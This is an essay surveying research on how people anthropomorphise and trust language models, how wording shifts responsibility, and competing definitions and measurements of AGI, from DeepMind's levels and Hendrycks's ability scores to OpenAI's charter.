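The smallest change experimenters have tried is to the pronoun. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 1,530 American adults interact with a mock LLM that called itself either "I" or "The system". Some participants only read its answers, and others also heard them. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, was consistently less inclined to anthropomorphise it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), a similar experiment with 2,165 people, found that adding a voice made the system seem more human and its information more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested.

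A stronger treatment is to tell people outright what an LLM is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. (This is Allison Chen, not the Chen of the *Nature* article.) One group watched no video, and three other groups each watched a different video, all under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how an LLM generates text, the "tool" video covered the tasks it suits, and the "companion" video presented it as a social partner with intentions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

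| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, which left the emotional ones close to the bottom of the scale. To check whether viewers were repeating what the video had just told them, the experimenters left out the five capacities it had mentioned, and the difference remained. Some participants may still have guessed what the experimenters were looking for.

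The companion video, which presented the software as more like a person, raised people's estimates of its mental capacities. But people who had seen it trusted an LLM's outputs less (4.31) than those who had seen the tool video (4.77).

Nine months later Allison Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect on beliefs. They also measured behaviour by asking participants eight obscure factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Participants answered after reading a reply from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the four groups differed by only two percentage points, which was not significant.

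The machine video did have one effect on behaviour, which was to make people more alert to contradictions. Those who had watched it agreed with 57 per cent of the self-contradictory replies, against an average of 62 per cent for all participants. This could not reliably help them avoid false answers, because the experimenters had made the contradictory replies right as often as the others, although a contradiction is a better sign of error outside the laboratory.

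In the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described LLMs either in human terms or in terms of computation. The wording did not change which mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. A poster carries less weight than a full paper, but people come across passing metaphors in the news more often than five-minute videos about what LLMs are, and the effect of everyday wording may be smaller than the video experiment suggests.

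The model's own words probably matter more. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) listed 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have a body, expressing feelings and trying to build a relationship with the user. An LLM played the user in 960 conversations with each of four models, and other LLMs checked the replies for these behaviours. In all four models, the most common were showing empathy, agreeing with the user's feelings and saying "I". The models did these things most when the user wanted a friend or a life coach.

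Each conversation had five exchanges, and for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange. This is a good reason to test models over several exchanges, but it does not show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on. A model with the same small chance of claiming a childhood in every reply would make its first such claim after the opening exchange about 80% of the time.

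Ibrahim and colleagues then asked 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many of these behaviours and the second to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4 and the second 3.25, a larger shift than the companion video had produced. Because the two versions differed in many ways at once, the result does not show which behaviours matter. The experiment also did not measure whether people trusted the more human-like version more.

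*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) suggests that trust depends on which human trait people see in a chatbot. Everyone in the study used the same chatbot, but the researchers told some people that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative ones and others that it had none. Those who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and more effective. Caring and manipulative motives are both human traits, so people seem to have trusted the chatbot more because the description was flattering, not because it was human-like.

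Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people to rate an LLM's mental states and then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the LLM more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, but people who thought it more conscious were not. The experimenters did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else, such as good experiences with chatbots, could explain both the belief and the behaviour. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that all human terms are equally persuasive, and "intelligent" may be the one that matters most in the debate about AGI.

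In a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, two-thirds of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*. That figure includes people who thought it barely possible, which may be why it seems so much higher than the emotional ratings in the video experiment. Frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. Conversation may have persuaded them, as Colombatto suggests, or people who sense a mind in a chatbot may use it more. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* adds that non-experts do not understand consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

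In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common comparisons, at 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent. A program classed an answer as human-like if it estimated that "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". "Teacher" counts as human-like under this method and "library" does not, although a person might choose either just to say that AI answers questions.

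By this measure, human-like comparisons became 34 per cent more common over the period. They also became warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent. If human-like language simply inflated people's estimates of ability, implied competence should have risen too. People whose comparisons suggested warmth or competence trusted AI more, while human-likeness had a weaker link with trust. The survey cannot show whether the comparisons led to the trust or resulted from it.

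Most of these studies concern Americans' views of chatbots, and they did not measure whether people thought AGI was near or had already arrived. A higher rating for "having intentions" is poor evidence about that belief, since someone may believe in AGI because of test scores and still think that no machine has intentions. Researchers could directly test Mitchell's suggestion that people would see fewer minds in AI if it had a duller name. They would give two groups the same test results, call the goal "artificial general intelligence" for one and "advanced complex information processing" for the other, and ask both which jobs the system could do.

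### Who made the decision?

The claim that human-like wording obscures responsibility rests more on argument than on experiment. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, by Bender and Nanna Inie, objects to phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because they present the program as the one acting and hide the people who build and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) finds similar wording in legislation, which describes tools that "make" consequential decisions. It argues that this blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. People choose the training data, the goal and the threshold, and an institution chooses whether to use the result.

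Brookings would keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effects, and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for the software. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the program's developer, its training data and its threshold. This is good advice even if nobody believes the software has a mind. A buyer who orders a system that can "see an apple" has no grounds to reject a bad one unless the order also specifies the lighting and the permitted error rate.

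It is less clear that the verb itself shifts legal responsibility. Colorado's AI act of 2024 covered any system that makes "or is a substantial factor in making" an important decision, yet it placed its duties on the companies that develop and deploy such systems. Employers can also be liable for their employees' decisions, even though employees have minds of their own. A law can therefore describe an AI agent as deciding which stock to order and still hold the shopkeeper liable for the mistakes.

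In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". One small case cannot settle the law, but it shows a company trying and failing to use a chatbot's apparent agency as an excuse.

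Ordinary readers may be easier to sway than tribunals. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described an art-making program to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. Those who read about an agent gave the program more of the responsibility and the artist less. This supports the claim that wording can shift how people assign responsibility, although credit for a picture is much less serious than blame for a refused loan or a wrong diagnosis.

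### Failing the wrong test

Distrust of human terms can also lead to mistakes. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see human-like traits in animals. He argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar too. That argument does not apply to language models, which share no ancestors with us and resemble us because they learned from our texts.

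De Waal's work on testing does apply here. Elephants had failed to recognise themselves in a mirror that was much smaller than they were and stood outside their bars. In 2006 he and two colleagues put an elephant-sized mirror inside an enclosure at the Bronx Zoo. One of three elephants, Happy, repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror, so the earlier failure reflected the equipment as much as the elephants.

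In 2024, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two such errors in evaluating language models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, a model may answer badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet reliably give "the keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than "the keys to the cabinet is here". Answering the question requires the ability to talk about grammar as well as knowledge of it, and small children would fail too.

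The other error is to dismiss a model's success merely because its method differs from ours. A better reason for doubt would be that the method fails on new problems.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported a failure that tempts people into both anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models wrote out correct solutions for small stacks but failed completely from about ten discs on. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Near the point of failure, they also began to write less intermediate reasoning.

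Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism can both lead people to judge the model as if it were a person working through the puzzle on paper. Someone prone to anthropomorphism might say that the model understood the puzzle, since it can explain the recipe clearly, but lost patience. Someone prone to anthropocentrism might say that the model cannot reason, because a person who has the recipe and still cannot follow it has not understood it.

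A third explanation is that the chance of a mistake grows with the number of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the solution. Its chance of completing ten discs is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 per cent. For fifteen discs, which take 32,767 moves, the chance is practically zero. Critics also pointed out that the longest solutions would exceed the permitted answer length, although a solution for ten discs would fit.

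An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the model single positions from every stage of the ten-disc solution, in random order, and asking only for the next move. If the model were almost always right, it could apply the recipe, and the length of the task had caused its failures. If it did well near the start and badly in the middle, it had probably learned familiar openings. Unless the experimenter also changed the rules, asking for a program that solves the puzzle would be a weaker test, because textbooks contain one. People should take the same test and not be allowed to correct a move, because that would give them an advantage. A model that passed but made one mistake in every thousand steps would still need something to check its work on a thousand-step task.

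## Human ability as the yardstick (2023 to 2026)

Researchers need only fair rules to compare a model with people on one puzzle. To call the model "human-level", they must also decide which people to compare it with and how to combine results from many tasks. Since 2023, several groups have made these decisions differently.

### Levels by percentile

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much the driver still has to do. The team included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI in 2001. They studied nine earlier definitions, including Turing's test and the coffee test, and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, evaluators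 judge what a system can do, not how it does it. They consider the range of its abilities and how well it performs, and they do not require physical skills. A demonstrated ability counts even if nobody has put the system to work.

The resulting scheme classifies AI systems by level of performance and by scope, either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme with examples, some of which appear here.

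| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
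| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The Decoder's headline, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, came from the first row. On this scheme, AGI already existed in 2023 at level 1 but not at level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that systems of about 2024 still reached only level 1. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they also objected that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality, one of which requires success across most human cognitive domains.

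The higher levels are harder to reach than they sound because they compare a system with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. A system is competent at translating Finnish if it matches the median person who can translate Finnish, and a general system has to meet that standard on most tasks. Hardly any people could, since a good nurse is unlikely to also match the median translator, accountant and programmer. A typical person would probably remain at level 1. Muehlhauser had noticed the same unfairness in Nilsson's employment test.

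### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the well-educated adult as their standard, based their ten equally weighted abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory from psychology. The theory summarises a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests relate, and most of the major intelligence tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle layer, leaving out abilities such as smell, touch and the control of movement.

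| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage test includes questions such as "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" Both models earned their retrieval points by producing ideas and words fluently, and neither got any of the four points for avoiding false statements. GPT-5 could recognise and generate pictures but scored nothing for visual reasoning, which includes working out which flat shape folds into a given cube. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models, not for GPT-6 Astra or the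 other systems that people have since called AGI.

The definition describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, so anyone can use it to grade another model. This also prevents developers from training a model on the questions, but two graders can disagree. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for instructions or must act on its own.

The zero for storage also depends on what the grader counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model that cannot store what happened yesterday can reread a transcript of it, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. They argue that such methods are expensive and fail when the relevant experience spans weeks. That is a good reason to test long tasks, but a model with a harness that saves notes could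 still correctly answer the question about yesterday's visitor. If it did so reliably, a grader who judges by results would have to give it the points.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. One sample question asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and others cover calculus, the Congress of Vienna and Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would fall short, so a system could match most of them and still not count as AGI.

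### Nine full marks and a zero

Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine of the ten abilities and zero on the tenth. The method of Hendrycks and colleagues amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, which is 900 ÷ 10 = 90 per cent. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats both as members of one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

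((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

The number p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is right depends on how tasks use abilities. If every task needed just one ability, and the ten kinds of task were equally common, the arithmetic mean would be the share of tasks the system could do. If every task needed all ten abilities, each score were the chance that the ability does its part, and failures were independent, the chance of finishing a task would be the product of the ten scores. The geometric mean would rank systems in the same order as that product. Real work is a mixture. Managing a shop's stock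 requires memory of last week, but translating a letter doesn't. Anyone who wants a single practical score therefore needs to know how often each ability matters, which neither mean measures.

Fourati defends the stricter means because, in people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage, and because in engineering the weakest component often limits the whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also make the second point when they compare a mind to an engine, although their average lets a strong part make up for a broken one. But the geometric mean can mislead too. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer store new memories of events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Neither the 90 from an ordinary average nor the 0 from a geometric mean describes such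 a mind well.

Fourati's figures also show how sensitive the stricter means are to scores near zero. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored 0 for storage, but he reports 16 because he replaced the zero with 0.000001 to keep it from making the whole mean zero. With a floor a million times smaller, the same calculation gives about 4. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 per cent would lift its arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but its true geometric mean from 0 to 54.

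Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing one, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC puzzles, two settings of GPT-5 got about 10 and 18 per cent, and he notes that 24 is closer to these results than the model's arithmetic mean is. This is weak support for his method, because the percentages measure different things and a different range for p would have changed the score.

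The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a system seems, but not whether it counts as AGI under this definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 per cent and either mean reaches 100 only when all ten scores do. How close a system seems matters to anyone who extends the line from 27 to 57 to forecast a date. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights, since a system can earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it.

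### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's second attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the total and lists ten faculties of its own. Legg was again on the team. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

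An evaluator gives the same private tests of each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The evaluator then reports the percentage of these adults that the system beats on each faculty. This corrects two faults in the earlier proposals, because the comparison group no longer consists of specialists and the evaluator measures its performance. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

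Most people would fail even the middle standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. But people's scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed the usual bell curve, one person in eleven would pass. A machine that met this standard would therefore be more evenly capable than about nine-tenths of the people in the comparison group.

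Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its harness and tools, because companies often do not reveal where the model ends and the tools begin. They admit this is awkward, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures the system's memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

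So far the framework is a plan, and it plots only three imaginary systems. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much a weakness in each faculty would affect real work.

### The g factor in people and in models

If one general ability explained all these scores, the problem of weights would mostly disappear, since the ten tests would all measure the same thing. The best-known candidate is the g factor, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. To find it, a researcher gives many people many tests, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. If ten tests all had correlations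 of 0.5 with one another, that sum would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55 per cent of the variation.

The calculation describes how people differ, but not why. One explanation is that some brains have more of a single resource. Another, which Godfrey Thomson worked out in 1916, needs no general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, which produces a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. The g factor is useful for predicting people's scores under either explanation.

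As with IQ tests, though, a prediction that works for people may not work for a machine. Similarly, countries with more hospitals may also have more universities because rich countries can afford more of both, but that doesn't mean a particular city with a large hospital has a university.

Researchers have since looked for a general factor among language models by treating each model as if it were a person taking a set of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text. That study used 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a small sample for this method. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6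 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, where a single component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation on five benchmarks. But in the same analysis, scores on a test of programming and a difficult test of general knowledge were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Some of the paper's correlations may be based on as few as five models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

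In most of these results, a model that does well on one common benchmark usually does well on the rest. This can be explained without assuming one general ability, because developers make newer models larger, train them on more text and use more computing power, which improves many skills at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, one of them by Ilić and Gignac, that found models' capabilities closely related to the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac also ask in their title whether the factor indicates "artificial general intelligence or achievement". Achievement here means what somebody has learned from instruction, and a model trained on more textbooks would have more of it in every subject. The result may also reflect the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own strong factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much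 the same thing.

Factor analysis also cannot reveal that every model lacks an ability, because it works on differences between models. If all 156 models had scored zero on remembering yesterday's conversation, that test would not have correlated with any other, and the general factor among the other tests would have looked just as strong. Models can therefore show a large general factor and still be completely unable to do something that nearly every person can do.

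### Are people general?

In December 2025 a public argument broke out over whether people are a suitable model of generality. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who teaches at New York University, holds that human intelligence is specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that they can learn anything computable, as a Turing machine can, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

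LeCun and three colleagues answered the following year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ black-and-white pictures on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each picture can go in either of two groups, so there are 2^(2⁴⁰⁰) possible rules for sorting them. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could tell apart at most 2^(10¹⁵) rules, which is practically none of them, because 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 10¹²⁰.

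The count is correct, but it applies to every machine that anyone could build, so nobody and nothing meets LeCun's standard for "general". Nearly all those rules are also patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. The count refutes a claim to unlimited generality, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Hassabis's standard is too loose, because almost every computer has the bare power to compute. A person with a pencil and endless paper can carry out any program, as Turing's "paper machine" did, but so can a home computer with endless storage. If that were enough for general intelligence, AGI would have arrived decades ago.

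A useful meaning lies between the two, and most of the argument concerns how much people can learn in a lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only to tasks that mattered in our evolution. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other people are worse, since an ordinary computer can beat him. This is true, but it concerns how good people are rather than how general they are, the distinction that Musser drew with the pocket calculator. People learn chess, calculus and how to fly an aircraft, though evolution prepared no one for them. That range is wide compared with those of other animals and of every program before language models.

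### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues take the dispute as a reason for the field to give up AGI as its goal. They sort definitions along two axes. One is whether a system has to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They say a useful definition must also be feasible, so that something could satisfy it; consistent, so that a definition of something general describes something general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. By these criteria, they reject all the definitions they examine.

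| Definition | Verdict | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Inconsistent | Leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
| Chollet | Inconsistent | Calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" |
| Morris and colleagues | Not feasible | High performance on so many tasks would need unlimited resources |
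| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | Covers every computable environment |
| OpenAI's economic definition | Inconsistent in one row, not assessable in another | Covers only paid work; the list of tasks keeps growing |

Goldfeder and colleagues call the definitions from Hendrycks, Hassabis and Chollet inconsistent, but their objection is to the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their standard "educated-adult AI", the objection would no longer apply, even though every test and score would be the same. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the name of a field's final goal affects what people try to build. That may be so, but it is an argument for a new name. Their verdict on Legg and Hutter is also too harsh, since Legg and Hutter's equation sets no pass mark.

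Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such systems to specialise, as AlphaFold does in proteins, and argue that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also be the one that does the laundry.

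SAI does reasonably well on feasibility, because a system that learns skills as it needs them does not have to hold all of them at once. Taken literally, though, "any task" is too broad. No system can exceed a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so the definition needs an exception for tasks with a ceiling on performance.

Its name is also consistent, because it does not describe it as general. But the definition still describes a general learner, since something that can learn any human task is general even if each thing it learns to do is narrow. Drexler's pool of services had the same structure, with specialised programs and an open-ended ability to develop more of them. The advice to specialise therefore applies to the finished programs, while the definition describes whatever produces them.

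SAI is harder to assess than some of the definitions it is meant to replace. Learning speed can only be measured on particular tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, so it is unclear which tasks outside the human range count. To check the claim about any human task, an evaluator would need the same ever-growing list that led them to reject OpenAI's wording. Measured speed can also mislead, because a company could halve the learning time by renting more computers, and a system that had secretly been trained on a task would appear to learn it at once. Chollet's formula was meant to correct for such training by counting prior knowledge and experience. Hendrycks and colleagues at least published tasks that a grader can use now.

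### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that human intelligence is a good model of generality, but they are more interested in what happens when a machine's strengths and weaknesses form a pattern no person has. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and admit that the terms are relative to us. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it works as we do. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity in conversation.

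Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence has no single summit, contrary to the common expectation that AI will progress from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's observation that chatbots far surpass us in some respects but fail at things most adults find easy, such as counting. To match a normal person, such a system would have to get worse at some tasks as well as better at others. Developers have little reason to make it worse, so it may become superhuman in most respects without ever resembling a person. Anyone who waits for that resemblance as a warning could miss the arrival of superintelligence.

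Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, are their main example of strangeness. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it the wrong label. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood what was in the picture. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation in 2019. They altered pictures until a classifier mislabelled them, for instance labelling a dog as a cat, and then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. These labels looked like errors to people, but the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must have contained real patterns that go with cats and that people cannot see.

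Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, even to people who have measured them. This does not mean that people lack general intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single bizarre error does not mean that a machine lacks it either.

The comparison with illusions leaves out people's ability to discover an illusion and allow for it. They measure with a ruler, or warn pilots about misleading lights on a runway. A fair test of a machine would therefore also check whether it can detect its mistake by other means and avoid it next time. A system that keeps making the error after seeing the evidence has a more serious limitation than one that learns to correct for it.

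How much an odd failure proves also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI requires matching an educated adult on every ability, one lasting failure on a required task refutes the claim that a machine has it, however strange the machine's intelligence may be. The same failure hardly matters if AGI means competence at most tasks. A driverless car that misreads an altered stop sign is dangerous under either definition.

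Strange failures matter for both because they make a model's abilities harder to predict. A law graduate who can draft a contract can almost certainly count its clauses, so an employer need not ask. If a model drafts the contract but miscounts the clauses, the employer cannot safely infer its untested abilities from the ones it has shown, and those untested abilities include some at which it might excel.

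Some systems with uneven abilities can still be ranked. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, so no choice of weights for the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead. Comparing GPT-5 with a particular adult is harder, because it may know far more chemistry than she does but be unable to remember her name the next day. Which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights, but an employer who needs someone to greet returning customers can choose between them without weighting their abilities.

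## Charters, contracts and claims that AGI has arrived (2018 to 2026)

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on job performance rather than intelligence, much as an employer can judge who greets customers better without deciding who is more intelligent. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whether by building it or by helping others to do so.

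A system can meet this definition without understanding anything or resembling a person, so Searle's Chinese room argument is no objection to it. It also concerns results that somebody will pay for, which is what investors and governments mostly want to know about. But nearly every word in the definition is open to interpretation.

### Eleven words in a charter

The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" but does not specify how much supervision that allows. Most people would apply the phrase to a program that runs a lawyer's office for a month without help, but not to one that drafts a contract whenever the lawyer asks, and many possible programs lie between the two. Autonomy also depends on what a program is permitted to do. A bank may require a person to approve every loan even if its software would do better alone, and the charter does not specify whether such software qualifies.

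A machine can "outperform" people in quality, speed or price, and these may conflict. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but costs a hundredth as much could take most of the professional's customers. The comparison also depends on what tools the people have. The standard is fixed if a machine has to beat accountants who work without AI, but it rises with every new model if they use the latest LLM. In that case, the LLM alone can outperform an accountant only when the accountant makes its results worse.

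"Most" is ambiguous because work can be measured by the number of people who do it or by the wages they earn. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Forty do office work for $70,000 a year each, and sixty cook, build or care for people for $30,000 each. A system that outperforms people at all the office work and none of the rest covers the work of 40 per cent of workers, but that work earns 61 per cent of all wages ($2.8 million of $4.6 million). The system is therefore AGI only if "most" refers to wages.

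A system can also stop meeting the charter's definition because it lowers the price of the work it does. If it does the office work for a tenth of the old price, and customers buy no more of it than before, that work is worth $280,000 a year. The other jobs are still worth $1.8 million, so the system's share of valuable work drops to 13 per cent, although its abilities are the same. An evaluator can avoid this by using prices from a fixed year, but the charter does not specify one.

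It also matters whether "work" means separate tasks or whole jobs. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the experts' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, framed in terms of occupations, the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Because "economically valuable" suggests paid work, looking after a child may also count when a nanny does it but not when a parent does.

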